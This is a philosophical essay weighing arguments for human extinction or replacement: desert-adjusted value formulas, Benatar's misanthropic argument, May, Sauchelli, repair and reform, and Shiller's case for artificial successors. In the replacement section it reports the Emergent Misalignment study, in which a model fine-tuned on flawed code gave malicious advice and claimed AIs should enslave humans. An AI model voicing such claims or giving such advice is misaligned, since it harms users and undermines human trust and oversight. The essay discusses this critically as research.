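The following numbers are only an illustration, but they show how such an argument would work. Let *w* be how well someone's life goes and *d* how well she deserves it to go. When *w* is greater than *d*, her life counts

*w* − 1.5(*w* − *d*).

The second part is a penalty for having more than one deserves. If a decent person deserves 10 and has 10, there is no penalty, and her life counts as 10. A wicked person who deserves −10 but also has 10 has 20 more than he deserves, so the penalty is 30 and his life counts as 10 − 30 = −20.

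A population of ninety decent and ten wicked people therefore totals 900 − 200 = 700. A hundred decent successors who were just as happy would total 1,000. Without the penalty, both populations would total 1,000, so the whole difference is due to desert.

The total value falls as the share of wicked people rises. Each wicked life cancels the value of two decent ones, so the total reaches zero when exactly two thirds of the population are decent. With 66 decent people and 34 wicked ones, the total is −20, so an empty world would be better even though all hundred people are happy.

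The total also depends on population size. If the human population grew to 150, with the same proportion of wicked people, its total would be 1,050, more than the successors' total. Someone who thinks population size is irrelevant could compare averages instead, but then a population of one decent person would be better than a population of a million with a single villain among them.

The multiplier of 1.5 makes the formula very harsh. Each unit of happiness beyond what someone deserves lowers the value of her life by half a unit, a penalty that applies to wrongdoers in Feldman's game but to everyone under the formula. Suppose a kind but lazy man deserves 3 and has 3, so that his life has a value of 3. If he wins the lottery and rises to 10, the value of his life falls to −0.5. A critic of humanity might welcome this result, because extinction could then be better even without torturers,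 if enough ordinary people lived in undeserved comfort. But it is hard to believe that winning the lottery makes a mildly good man's life worse than nothing. Feldman thinks that when a deserving person gets more than she deserves, the extra happiness still adds value, but less and less of it.

Other formulas treat happiness beyond what a person deserves less harshly. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, modified Feldman's theory so that each unit beyond what a person deserves adds some fraction of a unit. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, describes a view on which justice is satisfied once people have at least what they merit, with no penalty for happiness beyond that. The table applies four rules to the same ninety decent and ten wicked people.

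| Happiness beyond what is deserved | One wicked, happy life | Total for the population | When the total falls below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds one unit | 10 | 1,000 | Never |
| Each unit adds a quarter of a unit | −5 | 850 | Fewer than one third are decent |
| Each unit subtracts half a unit | −20 | 700 | Fewer than two thirds are decent |
| A wicked person's happiness counts zero | 0 | 900 | Never |

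The last rule removes the case for extinction. It counts a wicked person's happiness as zero rather than as a negative, so the total is 10 times the number of decent people. An empty world is never better than this population, and is equally good only if the population includes no decent people. A hundred decent successors would still have a higher total, 1,000 to our 900, which is a reason to prefer them to us but not to prefer an empty world.

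Ross's comparison does not help us choose between these rules. We may prefer a miserable torturer to a happy one, but it doesn't follow that a happy torturer is worse than nobody. When we wish he had never existed, we are probably thinking of his victims. To set them aside, imagine a man with a cruel character who has lived contentedly alone on an island since he was a boy, with nobody to hurt. Perhaps his happiness is worth less than a kind man's, but it is hard to see why the world would be better without him. This favours the rule that stops at zero, at least for people whose only fault is their character.

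The harm people do to others has to be counted separately, including harm to animals, which the illustration leaves out. Feldman considered only people, for simplicity, but Vessel (2021), in *Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism, People, and Animals*, applies his theory to animals as well. If the hundred people kept thousands of hens in misery, the total could fall below zero under any of the four rules, but because of the hens' suffering rather than because the people were happier than they deserved.

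### What a better total proves

Suppose the harsh formula is correct and a population contains sixty decent and forty wicked people. Its total is 600 − 800 = −200, so it would have been better if none of them had existed. But killing them all would not bring about that outcome, because the sixty decent people are already alive and would get less than they deserve if they died early. Feldman makes a similar point about deserving people whose lives have negative value because they have so little. He says it would be a mistake to kill them to remove that negative value from the world, because death would leave them with even less of what they deserve.

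His reply does not protect the wicked, who have more happiness than they deserve. Under the harsh formula, a wicked man's life counts for more if it ends before he enjoys another 5 units of happiness, because losing those units reduces the penalty by 7.5. Under the rule that adds a quarter of a unit, those 5 units would add 1.25, so ending his life early would make things worse, although it might still have been better if he had never been born. But even under the harsh formula, killing everybody would not be best. Without the forty wicked people, the remaining sixty would total 600, which is better than both the mixed population and an empty world.

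The two groups are harder to separate before birth, since nobody knows which children will become wicked. If we expected more than a third of future people to be wicked and happy, the harsh formula would favour having no more children. That is a prediction about people who have not done anything yet, and the wicked ones would have to be bad enough to deserve suffering, not merely flawed.

We need another premise to get from a ranking of populations to a conclusion about what anyone may do. Feldman (2012), a utilitarian, supplies one in *Desert*. He explains that adjusting for desert is meant to let us maintain that we should always make the world as good as we can. Someone who accepts this might conclude that we should make way for better successors if nothing else would produce as much value. But that conclusion would not depend on humanity's having lost a right through wrongdoing. By the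 same principle, a hundred decent people who each deserve and have 10 units of welfare should make way for a hundred who each deserve and have 20, although the first hundred have done nothing wrong.

Anyone who believes that people have rights against being killed will reject the principle, but can still accept the ranking. In Feldman's theory, a life can have negative value because the person got less than they deserved, as well as because they wronged others. If the blameless people of a village each deserved 100 units of pleasure and got one, each life would count as −49. An empty valley would rank higher, but the villagers would still have a claim to live there and, if anything, a claim to the other 99 units.

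## Continuing harm, reform and repair

Some philosophers argue that people should stop having children because the children would go on doing great harm. This argument doesn't depend on guilt or desert. An owner might similarly decide not to breed from a dog that keeps biting children, as its mother did, only because she expects the puppies would bite too. Acting on the argument would not require anyone to die early.

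### Benatar's misanthropic argument

David Benatar's best-known argument for anti-natalism concerns the harm that people suffer by being alive. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, gave a separate argument about the harm they do to others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* explains, it has two premises:

1. If a species causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and will probably go on doing so, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of it.
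2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
3. Therefore, we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A good enough reason can defeat a presumptive duty, as a medical emergency defeats a promise to meet someone for lunch. Benatar thinks reasons for having children very rarely, if ever, defeat this one. The duty concerns only one's own procreation. He isn't claiming that anyone should kill the members of a harmful species or stop them from breeding.

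Most of his evidence is for the second premise. He points to hundreds of millions of deaths in mass killings, and attributes the deaths of 11.1 percent of the world's people to Genghis Khan alone. He adds everyday wrongs such as lying and breaking promises, and notes that many of the worst tyrants ruled until they died or retired in peace. He also thinks people tend to conform and obey authority, even when this leads them to hurt others.

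The numbers for animals are much larger. By Benatar's figures, humans slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill another 103.6 billion aquatic animals. About 5 billion more sea animals die in nets meant for something else, and laboratories experiment on at least 115 million animals. Newer counts are higher. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization now records more than 80 billion land animals a year, and Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024 that people catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish. (Estimates for fish vary widely because governments record catches by weight.)

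Benatar's environmental evidence includes pollution, global warming, the destruction of rainforests and the thinning of the ozone layer. Some of it is out of date. He describes the human population as growing exponentially, but its growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, and in 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it. The other problems are still serious, but the ozone treaty is evidence that humans can sometimes stop doing harm on a global scale.

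### Harm by some and children for all

Benatar's argument against having children requires only that a new child is likely to cause significant harm, not that every human being is dangerous. Very few children grow up to be murderers, so the risk of murder gives most couples little reason not to have a child. The harm caused by eating meat gives them a stronger reason, because most people eat meat. Benatar estimates that the average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

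May gives figures for the United States that lead to a similar total. Americans slaughter about 130 million pigs, 8 billion chickens and 32 million cows a year, which comes to roughly 25 pigs, 1,550 chickens and 6 cows for each person over 65 years of eating meat. (May's own figure is 65 cows, but Americans would have to slaughter ten times as many cows as he says they do.)

Parents have some influence over this number. Suppose a couple raise their daughter as a vegetarian, and she has a 40 percent chance of remaining one all her life. On Benatar's estimate, she would be expected to eat about 1,000 animals instead of 1,690. He could fairly ask what would justify even that. But another couple might live in a farming village where people rarely eat meat and have never bought any from a factory farm. Their child would probably do far less harm, yet the first premise applies equally to both couples,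 because both children would be human. The premise rests on the claim that a new child is likely to do great harm, and that claim is much stronger for the first couple.

Benatar could reply that the villagers' grandchildren may move to a city and eat as city people do. This could happen, but the argument would then depend on how people will live in future. The argument best supports a duty not to have children who will live in very harmful ways, and this duty could apply to many people without applying to everyone.

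Benatar argues that the good people do could defeat the duty only if it outweighed the harm to billions of animals as well as the harm to people. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, since those generations would not exist if everyone followed the duty. But the same reasoning seems to rule out counting harm to them. He could appeal to the asymmetry in his better-known argument, on which the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. The misanthropic argument would then depend on the better-known one, at least for harm that future people do to each other. Harm to wild animals would still count without the asymmetry, since they will exist whether or not we have children.

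### May's balance of goods and harms

In *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), Todd May sees more good in human life than Benatar does. He thinks most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness, and that humans can enjoy things other animals mostly can't, such as finishing a long project or looking forward to a holiday. He also values our ability to reflect on who we are and choose how to live. The case for extinction therefore depends mainly on what humans do to other animals.

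May thinks that if you knew your child would grow up to be another Hitler or Stalin, you would be obliged not to have the child, however much you would have loved him. He then asks us to suppose that all our children together will do irreparable harm to other creatures, and that the good they do will not make up for it. This might be a reason, perhaps an overriding one, for nobody to have children.

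May suggested in Literary Hub that humanity might face a "moral hanging", meaning that it might be right to give up our future because we would otherwise go on doing wrong. But he also thinks humans could limit or abolish factory farming and reduce the damage they do to forests and the climate. If so, the term hardly fits humanity, which could stop doing harm but hasn't yet. Accordingly, in a passage that Daily Philosophy quotes, May says only that if we can't find a more morally sensitive way to live, "the world might be better off without us".

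Kidd, who reviewed the book there, objects to treating human abilities as offsetting the harm. Running a slaughterhouse takes intelligence and cooperation, as running an orchestra does. But most human goods, including music, don't depend on factory farms. Comparing our present way of life with extinction therefore leaves out the option of closing the farms and keeping those goods.

Some invented numbers show how much the option to stop later matters. Suppose each generation's human goods are worth 100 and its harm to other creatures counts as −150, for a total of −50, while an empty world counts as zero. Reform would reduce the harm to −30, raising the total to 70. If people had to choose now between extinction and continuing permanently, continuing would be better if the chance of reform were above about 42 percent. Suppose instead that they could wait one generation and stop having children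 if reform had failed. The extra generation would add −50 and ten reformed generations would add 700, so waiting would be better than extinction now if the chance of reform were above about 7 percent.

This calculation is too favorable to humans in one respect, because animals in cages bear most of the harm of waiting, while most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. A hen suffering now gains nothing if humans treat her descendants better in thirty years. The possibility of reform therefore does little to excuse people who are not trying to bring it about.

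### Sauchelli's collective duty

The duty not to procreate that Benatar proposes applies to each prospective parent separately. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, sets out an argument that we share a duty to end all human procreation. He says in a footnote that he doesn't believe we should end humanity, and that he will criticise the argument himself if he has time.

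Sauchelli begins by suggesting that some evils are so bad that no number of good things could make up for them. Similarly, it seems reasonable to prefer waking up with a slightly stiff finger for any number of years to suffering extreme torture once. If so, perhaps no number of very small pains is as bad as torture. He defines a *supreme evil* as an event that makes human existence bad overall, however much there is of the kinds of good currently available to humanity. His examples include the Holocaust and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. Supreme evils also add up, so we can avoid making the total worse even though we can't redeem the past.

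He uses this idea to answer Daniel Pallies, who argues in *Pessimism and procreation* (2023) that having children would often be permissible even if life were bad for them, because we can often know that they will approve of having been created. Pallies compares this to waking your wife to show her the funny position your baby is sleeping in. She would be better off asleep, but she'll be glad you woke her. Sauchelli replies that Stalin's approval of his own existence would hardly have justified creating him. Most children will not grow up to do what Stalin did, but he thinks each of them helps to continue a species that will almost certainly commit more supreme evils.

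Sauchelli concludes that we have a collective responsibility to stop procreating, and that most people should do their share by having no children. Following the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher, he says unorganised people can have a joint duty if they can act together fairly easily, it is clear what each of them should do, and nobody has to make a disproportionate sacrifice. He thinks humans meet these conditions, since most people know how to avoid having children and a childless life can be a good one.

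But getting eight billion people to give up having children would take far more cooperation and self-denial than ending a war or closing the factory farms. If people could all agree to have no children to prevent atrocities, they could surely agree to stop committing them. So only a population that didn't need this collective duty could carry it out. Benatar's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because each couple can follow his advice without waiting for anyone else.

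Risk also poses a difficulty for the view that no amount of good can make up for a supreme evil. Suppose a peaceful island community has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a supreme evil over the next thousand years. If even that chance outweighs everything good about life there, the islanders must stop having children. If it doesn't, goods can outweigh a small enough risk of supreme evil, and reducing the risk becomes an alternative to extinction. Sauchelli relies on the claim that further supreme evils are almost certain, but he does not show that they would remain so if humans changed their institutions.

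Sauchelli also adds the condition that ending procreation must not itself cause further supreme evils. If births stopped tomorrow, in seventy years there would be nobody under seventy to grow food or nurse the sick, and millions of old people might starve. He therefore proposes a gradual, painless decline, perhaps with the help of future technology. But if every couple had one child, the population would take about ten generations, or three hundred years, to fall from eight billion to eight million. Many massacres could happen in that time, though people might also learn how to prevent them.

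### The world left behind

May expects that if humans died out, the suffering of other animals would fall dramatically. This is clearly right about farm animals, since nobody would breed chickens by the billion. The climate would be slower to benefit. The Point's *On Choosing Life* mentions research suggesting that lower birth rates alone would not help much within our lifetimes or our children's.

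The effect on the total amount of suffering is less clear. Forests would spread over old farmland, and many more wild animals would live in them. A common frog can lay more than a thousand eggs in a year, and nearly all her young die before they can breed. If young frogs can suffer, a recovering wetland might contain a great deal of suffering that has nothing to do with humans. People also occasionally help wild animals, as when they eliminated fox rabies from much of western Europe by leaving out bait containing vaccine.

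Benatar could reply that he is concerned with the harm humans *cause*, and that we shouldn't create harmful beings even if nature is cruel without them. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about duty and doesn't establish that the world would be better without us. May's conclusion requires the world to be better without us, because that is the question he asks.

### Successors who do harm

Benatar's first premise applies to other species as well as humans. He points out that we would condemn anyone who bred a new kind of animal as destructive as we are. The same should apply to people who create successors. If the successors would keep other animals in misery or massacre each other, the premise implies that we have a duty not to create them and that they would have a duty not to reproduce.

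Harm to humans also counts. Suppose engineers could build successors who would be gentle with animals and honest with each other but would kill every human to make room for themselves. Anyone who accepts the premise should refuse to build them, because they would cause billions of deaths. The premise might also rule out successors who merely did less harm than humans. If humans cause a hundred billion painful deaths a year and successors would cause ten billion, the successors would still cause death on a vast scale. Someone could amend the premise to say that we should continue whichever species does the least harm, but Benatar's version requires successors to be close to harmless.

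The words "will probably go on doing so" suggest that the premise applies only to a species with a harmful record. Newly created beings have no record, but it would be odd if that made it safe to create them, since we know less about how they would behave. If likely harm is the reason for the duty, uncertainty about successors should make us more careful about creating them.

### Reforming institutions and people

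Because the first premise concerns harm that will probably continue, successful reform would end the duty. May suggests fighting poverty as well as closing factory farms, because poor people often can't afford humanely raised meat. He also wants to slow deforestation by reducing population growth, mainly through better education and employment for women. These are ordinary political proposals, and he thinks the question of extinction makes them more urgent.

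Kidd doubts that humans will do enough, since they tend to prefer what is convenient to what is right. But *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2023) also argues that social practices and institutions encourage people to develop and exercise their failings. If a slaughterhouse pays its workers by the carcass, for example, it rewards them for ignoring an animal's distress. Changing how it pays them might do more good than urging them to be kind. The evidence that such reforms work on a large scale is mixed. Governments have abolished legal slavery and protected the ozone layer, but the number of animals humans slaughter has continued to rise.

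The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that better institutions will not be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their relatives and neighbours, give too little weight to the distant future, and are hardly more moved by a thousand deaths than by ten. These dispositions were less dangerous when nobody could kill more than a few people at once. Now a small group could release an engineered disease, and billions of people can damage the climate without feeling responsible. Persson and Savulescu therefore want moral education to be supplemented by research into biomedical *moral enhancement*, such as drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

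The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that being good requires the freedom to be bad. If a drug made it impossible for a man to hit his wife, he would deserve no credit for not hitting her. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who becomes more sympathetic is no less free than a person who was born that way, and can still act for reasons. They also imagine a "God Machine" that would prevent only gravely immoral acts, by changing people's minds just before they decided to commit them. They admit that this would take away some freedom, but think it might be worth the loss. Their reply seems right about ordinary sympathy, and the objection hardly matters for Benatar's argument, since a hen benefits just as much if the farmer who spares her deserves no credit for it.

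Moral enhancement faces more serious practical doubts. Persson and Savulescu discussed the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it could also make people favour their own group over outsiders. Later researchers have questioned whether such effects are reliable. Even if a drug worked, the people who most need to become more altruistic are the least likely to volunteer, and in 2008 Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancements, if anyone developed them, should be compulsory. A government with that power could easily confuse morality with obedience. Kidd (2023), in *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, also criticises the belief that we can mould human beings however we like.

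For now, moral enhancement is a research proposal, not a reason to expect that humans will soon behave better. If it ever succeeded through heritable genetic changes, humans might gradually become a kinder species. Sauchelli's definition of supreme evil is compatible with this, because it refers only to the kinds of good *currently* available to humanity. He also allows that humans might evolve into beings whose lives are valuable overall. People who accepted his argument might therefore have a reason to improve their descendants rather than have none.

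### Staying to repair the damage

In his review of May's book, Kidd asks whether we should stay to repair at least some of the damage we have done. Closing a factory that has poisoned a river stops the poisoning but doesn't clean the water. Humans have sometimes repaired damage they caused. Hunters had wiped out wild European bison by the 1920s, but conservationists later bred the few survivors in zoos and released their descendants into forests.

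Repairing past damage is a good reason for humanity to continue only if the repair exceeds the new damage people cause. Kidd observes that humans are keener on causing damage than on repairing it. The people who caused the damage can also spend their own lives repairing it without having children, and it may seem unfair to create children to repair what their parents damaged.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks past injustice gives us reasons to make amends but no reason to perpetuate the species. On his view, justice requires our institutions to be fair *if* there are people, but doesn't require that there be people. This is persuasive about wrongs among humans, since nobody will live under unfair institutions once there are no people, but less so about wrongs to other animals. Suppose we have buried toxic waste that will leak in three hundred years and kill everything in a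 lake unless someone maintains the barrier. The fish will be there whether or not we are, so we seem to owe it to them to make sure that somebody maintains it, though that could be a successor.

### Unfinished projects and past sacrifices

Knutzen does think there are other reasons to continue. He develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because some of its long endeavours aren't yet complete. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature. Art doesn't seem to have a goal of this kind. Picasso is supposed to have said after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can still want people to go on making art, but not in order to finish it.

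On this view, completing a project can be valuable even if it makes nobody happier. Knutzen imagines two futures in which people are equally well off on average. In one, humanity lasts longer and enjoys more total happiness, but achieves little. In the other, it ends sooner but reaches its full cultural potential. He thinks we have at least some reason to choose the shorter future because it would be more meaningful.

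This reason is probably too weak to justify continuing harm. Hardly anyone would say that we may keep hens in misery until we find out whether there is life on other planets, and Knutzen himself allows that moral goals may be more urgent. But science doesn't require factory farms, so it does give us a reason to prefer reform to extinction. It gives us little reason to prefer humans to successors who could also do science. Knutzen compares science to a relay race in which dead runners share in the team's victory, and successors who learned from us might count as part of our team.

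Kaczmarek and Beard also call their argument about our forebears the "Unfinished Business Account", though it is about obligations to particular people. In their main example, a stranger named Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think letting humanity end would waste our forebears' sacrifices in the same way.

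In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that creating people can benefit them. She also denies that we can betray anyone's trust if there was no prior agreement. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed me. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though they may be justified in doing so. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that whether we must make it more worthwhile depends partly on how much we would have to give up. They add that we are grateful to the people who prevented nuclear war, although many of us would never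 have been born if it had happened. They think this gratitude makes sense only if existence can be good for us.

Their most useful remark for a species with a bad record is that we owe it to our benefactors to attend to moral reasons, not to obey their wishes. Some of our ancestors died to conquer their neighbours, and we have no duty to make those sacrifices worthwhile by keeping the conquered land. Others died to abolish slavery. Their sacrifices become more worthwhile if their descendants are free and treat each other justly, and less worthwhile if humanity survives by returning to slavery. Obligations to the past therefore favour reform over both extinction and carrying on as before.

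### Justice and the worth of human life

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, shortly before the passage about the last murderer on the island, Kant wrote that if justice perishes, it is no longer worthwhile for human beings to live on the earth. He was arguing that we must not abandon justice even when we would gain by doing so, though out of context the remark could suggest that an unjust species may as well be destroyed. He says, for example, that a court should reject a proposal to spare a condemned criminal who agrees to dangerous medical experiments, because justice that someone can buy is not justice. Killing innocent people to create a better world would be an even clearer case of giving up justice for a benefit.

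The American political philosopher John Rawls returned to Kant's remark at the end of *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He wrote that if a reasonably just society of peoples is impossible and human beings are largely amoral, "if not incurably cynical and self-centered", one might ask with Kant whether it is worthwhile for us to live on the earth. Rawls believed that such a society is possible, and he wrote that we must not let the Holocaust and other great evils destroy our hope for it, because that would complete the victory of those who committed them.

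Both parts of Rawls's condition are about what humans are capable of. A long record of injustice is evidence, but not proof, that they can't do better. In a 1784 essay that Knutzen quotes, Kant suggested that human reason might need an immense series of generations to develop fully, each passing on what it had learned. If he was right, it may be too early to judge humanity by its record. But this argument becomes less convincing with every generation that fails to improve, and humans have killed other people and animals while learning.

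Rawls's standard is also easier to meet than Benatar's. His theory of justice is about how people treat one another. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he did not include animals among those to whom we owe justice. A peaceful society of peoples could therefore meet his standard while slaughtering 80 billion animals a year. Someone who thinks the worth of human life also depends on how we treat animals would have to ask whether humans could ever live without doing harm on that scale. Hundreds of millions of people already eat no meat, so it is at least possible for many humans to avoid much of that harm.

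## The case for replacement by better beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017) thinks that once we can create artificial beings whose lives would be much better than ours, we should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to them. Benatar and May reach a similar conclusion because they worry about the harm that future humans would do. Shiller's argument would apply even to a morally perfect species, provided that its successors would have better lives.

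### What Shiller assumes

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt, and have free will in whatever sense humans have it. He thinks it reasonable to guess that this will be possible by the end of the century. In a footnote, he sketches an argument that machines can be conscious, though he doesn't try to prove it. If neurons control our behaviour, and engineers can build parts that do what neurons do, they could assemble those parts into a creature that acts just as we do. We already believe that other animals have experiences when similar processes make them behave as we do, so we would be under considerable pressure to believe the same of this creature. Shiller's case depends heavily on this assumption, because machines that felt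 nothing would have no happiness to promote.

Shiller also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave human vices out of these minds. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we have inherited bodies that wear out, desires we can't satisfy, and tendencies to be cruel and biased against outsiders. He lists joint pain and cruelty together because both make lives go worse. An intelligent being needn't have any of these flaws, and he thinks we could make creatures that are wise, loyal, good-humoured and never ill.

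Experiments with today's language models suggest that it may be hard to build successors without vices. Engineers train these models on human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty and prejudice, and further training can produce bad tendencies that nobody chose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. About a fifth of its answers to test questions on unrelated subjects then contained malicious advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the examples gave a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a computer security class. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples could reverse the change, so an artificial vice may be easier to correct than a human one if somebody notices it. Engineers who miss it, however, could build it into every member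 of the next generation.

### From future generations to replacement

Suppose a government can burn its coal quickly and get rich, or burn it slowly and leave a cooler planet. Its choice will change who is later born. Those born on the hotter planet can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since they would never have existed without it. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit. Shiller expresses this view in his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who they are.

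Shiller's argument for replacement uses the corresponding principle about benefits, the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future generations much better off, again even if doing so will affect who they are. He argues that anyone who accepts the principle about harm should accept this one too.

Shiller is highly suspicious of the distinction behind one possible objection, that doing harm is worse than merely allowing people to have worse lives. He thinks the distinction seems plausible mainly because people confuse it with the one between intending a harm and foreseeing it, which is irrelevant to both principles. It doesn't help to say instead that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because when our choice determines who will exist, no particular person's well-being goes up or down. We are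 choosing between different populations, one with lower well-being and one with higher, and a rule against choosing the lower looks very much like a rule in favour of choosing the higher. We also can't say that we are only leaving history on its existing course, because that course depends on what we choose.

Shiller adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm as well as some good. If the benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly adopt any of these policies.

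This last point is true, but it supports a weaker principle than he needs. Suppose a vaccination programme will save a thousand lives in the next century and cause ten deaths. The programme is permissible only if the lives it saves can outweigh the deaths. It doesn't follow that we must make sacrifices whenever they would produce future benefits. His point about levels of well-being is stronger, but it covers only the future populations, not what living people would have to give up. A factory owner may not pour waste into a river to save a thousand pounds, but she isn't obviously required to spend a thousand pounds cleaning up a river that somebody else polluted, even if the effect on the water would be the same.

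Shiller can answer that his principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices. Much then depends on how much people would lose by having no human children. Someone who never wanted children would lose very little. Many others want children more than almost anything else, and their sacrifice would be small only if they found raising an artificial child a good substitute. Adoption shows that parents can love a child who isn't biologically theirs, but adopted children are human, so this is only limited evidence that parents could love an artificial child.

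### Procreative beneficence and the thesis

Shiller compares his proposal with procreative beneficence, a principle that Julian Savulescu introduced in 2001. Under this principle, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one "who is expected to have the best life". Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as a couple at a fertility clinic choosing among several embryos to avoid one that would develop a painful disease. Shiller extends the principle to a choice between human and artificial children. He thinks it shouldn't matter that an artificial child is made of silicon if it would have the better life.

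Applying Savulescu's principle to machines extends it a long way. The couple at the clinic will have a human child of their own whichever embryo they choose. Someone could accept the principle for that choice and deny that a machine from a laboratory is among the children the couple "could have". Shiller prefers to rest his case on a principle of his own, because the benefits of replacement would continue through all later generations and so give us a much stronger reason to act than the happiness of one child would.

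His argument can be set out as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently.
2. Resources are finite, so land, energy and effort that support humans can't also support these beings.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this affects who will exist.
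4. Having artificial children instead of human ones would greatly improve the well-being of future generations and would cost us comparatively little.
5. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should bring about human extinction and use our resources to create and sustain them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. The replacement he defends is voluntary. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the one before. Although he writes of engineering our extinction, he doesn't defend forcing it on living people or ask anybody to commit suicide. Benatar expects the last generation to be miserable, but Shiller thinks it needn't be, since the last humans would have each other and their artificial children for company.

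He is also cautious about the word "should". He neither affirms nor denies that we are obliged to replace ourselves, and allows that we may do nothing wrong by keeping our species going. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having human children, and suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice to us. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do.

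The thesis could therefore be true even if humanity has a right to continue. A man who inherits a large house may be entitled to keep it, though it might be good of him to give it to a family that needs it more. If he refuses, the family has no right to throw him out. Likewise, artificial beings could not use Shiller's argument to justify taking the planet from humans who decide to stay.

### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

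One objection to replacement is that human imperfections make our lives better. A mountaineer values reaching the summit partly because she might have failed, and a life in which everyone got whatever they wanted might be happy but meaningless. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks we would be extraordinarily lucky if evolution had given us exactly the right ones. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will find financial security more meaningful later. If some imperfections are valuable, we could give them to artificial beings. These beings could have gambling problems or usually fail when they look for love, and they could live only as long as is good for them.

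He considers the worry that overcoming self-imposed limits is worth less than overcoming external ones. This seems to be a problem more for the designers than for the beings they design. If a woman's parents deliberately raised her in a cold, mountainous country, climbing its mountains is no less of an achievement for her, because she did not choose them.

A second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and that our traits result from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one defect may create another. Starting from scratch will probably be easier. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, while artificial beings might need no farmland or other organic resources.

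The first part of this reply is a forecast that could be wrong. If medicine raised human well-being almost to the artificial level, replacement would no longer *greatly* improve the future, and it would still deprive people of their human children. The reply about resources would remain, but it is a reason to have more beings rather than happier ones, and some philosophers doubt that we have any reason to increase the number of beings.

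The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial beings could vary far more than humans, whose bodies and goals are all similar. He adds that humans have destroyed much natural diversity, and that successors who needed less room could let much of the Earth return to its natural state. It may also be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied. Finally, he suggests keeping a small number of humans in a few communities, since the value of preserving a species is unlikely to depend on having more than that.

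This last concession is significant because humanity has not gone extinct if some humans remain. The highest estimate of the smallest self-sustaining population is 40,000 people, or 0.0005 percent of the eight billion now alive. Keeping that many would leave almost all the planet's resources for artificial beings. So if preserving the species has any value, Shiller's argument supports keeping a very small human population better than it supports extinction. He could reply that creating even 40,000 people would be unfair to them, because they would have worse lives than their artificial neighbours. But their lives could still be good, and creating machines instead would not give those same people better lives.

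### Better off and morally better

When Shiller says the artificial beings would be better, he means better *off*. He also expects them to be kinder than us, but his principle concerns only well-being. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 humans with a welfare of 60 each or 300 successors with a welfare of 90 each.

| Future population | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
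| 100 humans | 60 | 6,000 |
| 300 happier successors | 90 | 27,000 |
| 100 more virtuous successors | 60 | 6,000 |

The 300 successors have both the higher average and the higher total, so Shiller's principle favours them if our sacrifice is small enough. This is true even if they are no more honest or generous than humans.

The 100 successors in the last row are more virtuous than the humans but no happier. Shiller's principle gives us no reason to prefer them, because they would not improve the well-being of future generations. Any sacrifice we made for them, however small, would need another justification. We could agree with Ross that virtue is good in itself. But we would also need a principle requiring living people to make sacrifices for a more virtuous future, and such a principle is much more controversial than one about well-being. For example, parents who would give up a great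 deal to spare their grandchildren pain might give up very little to make them slightly more truthful.

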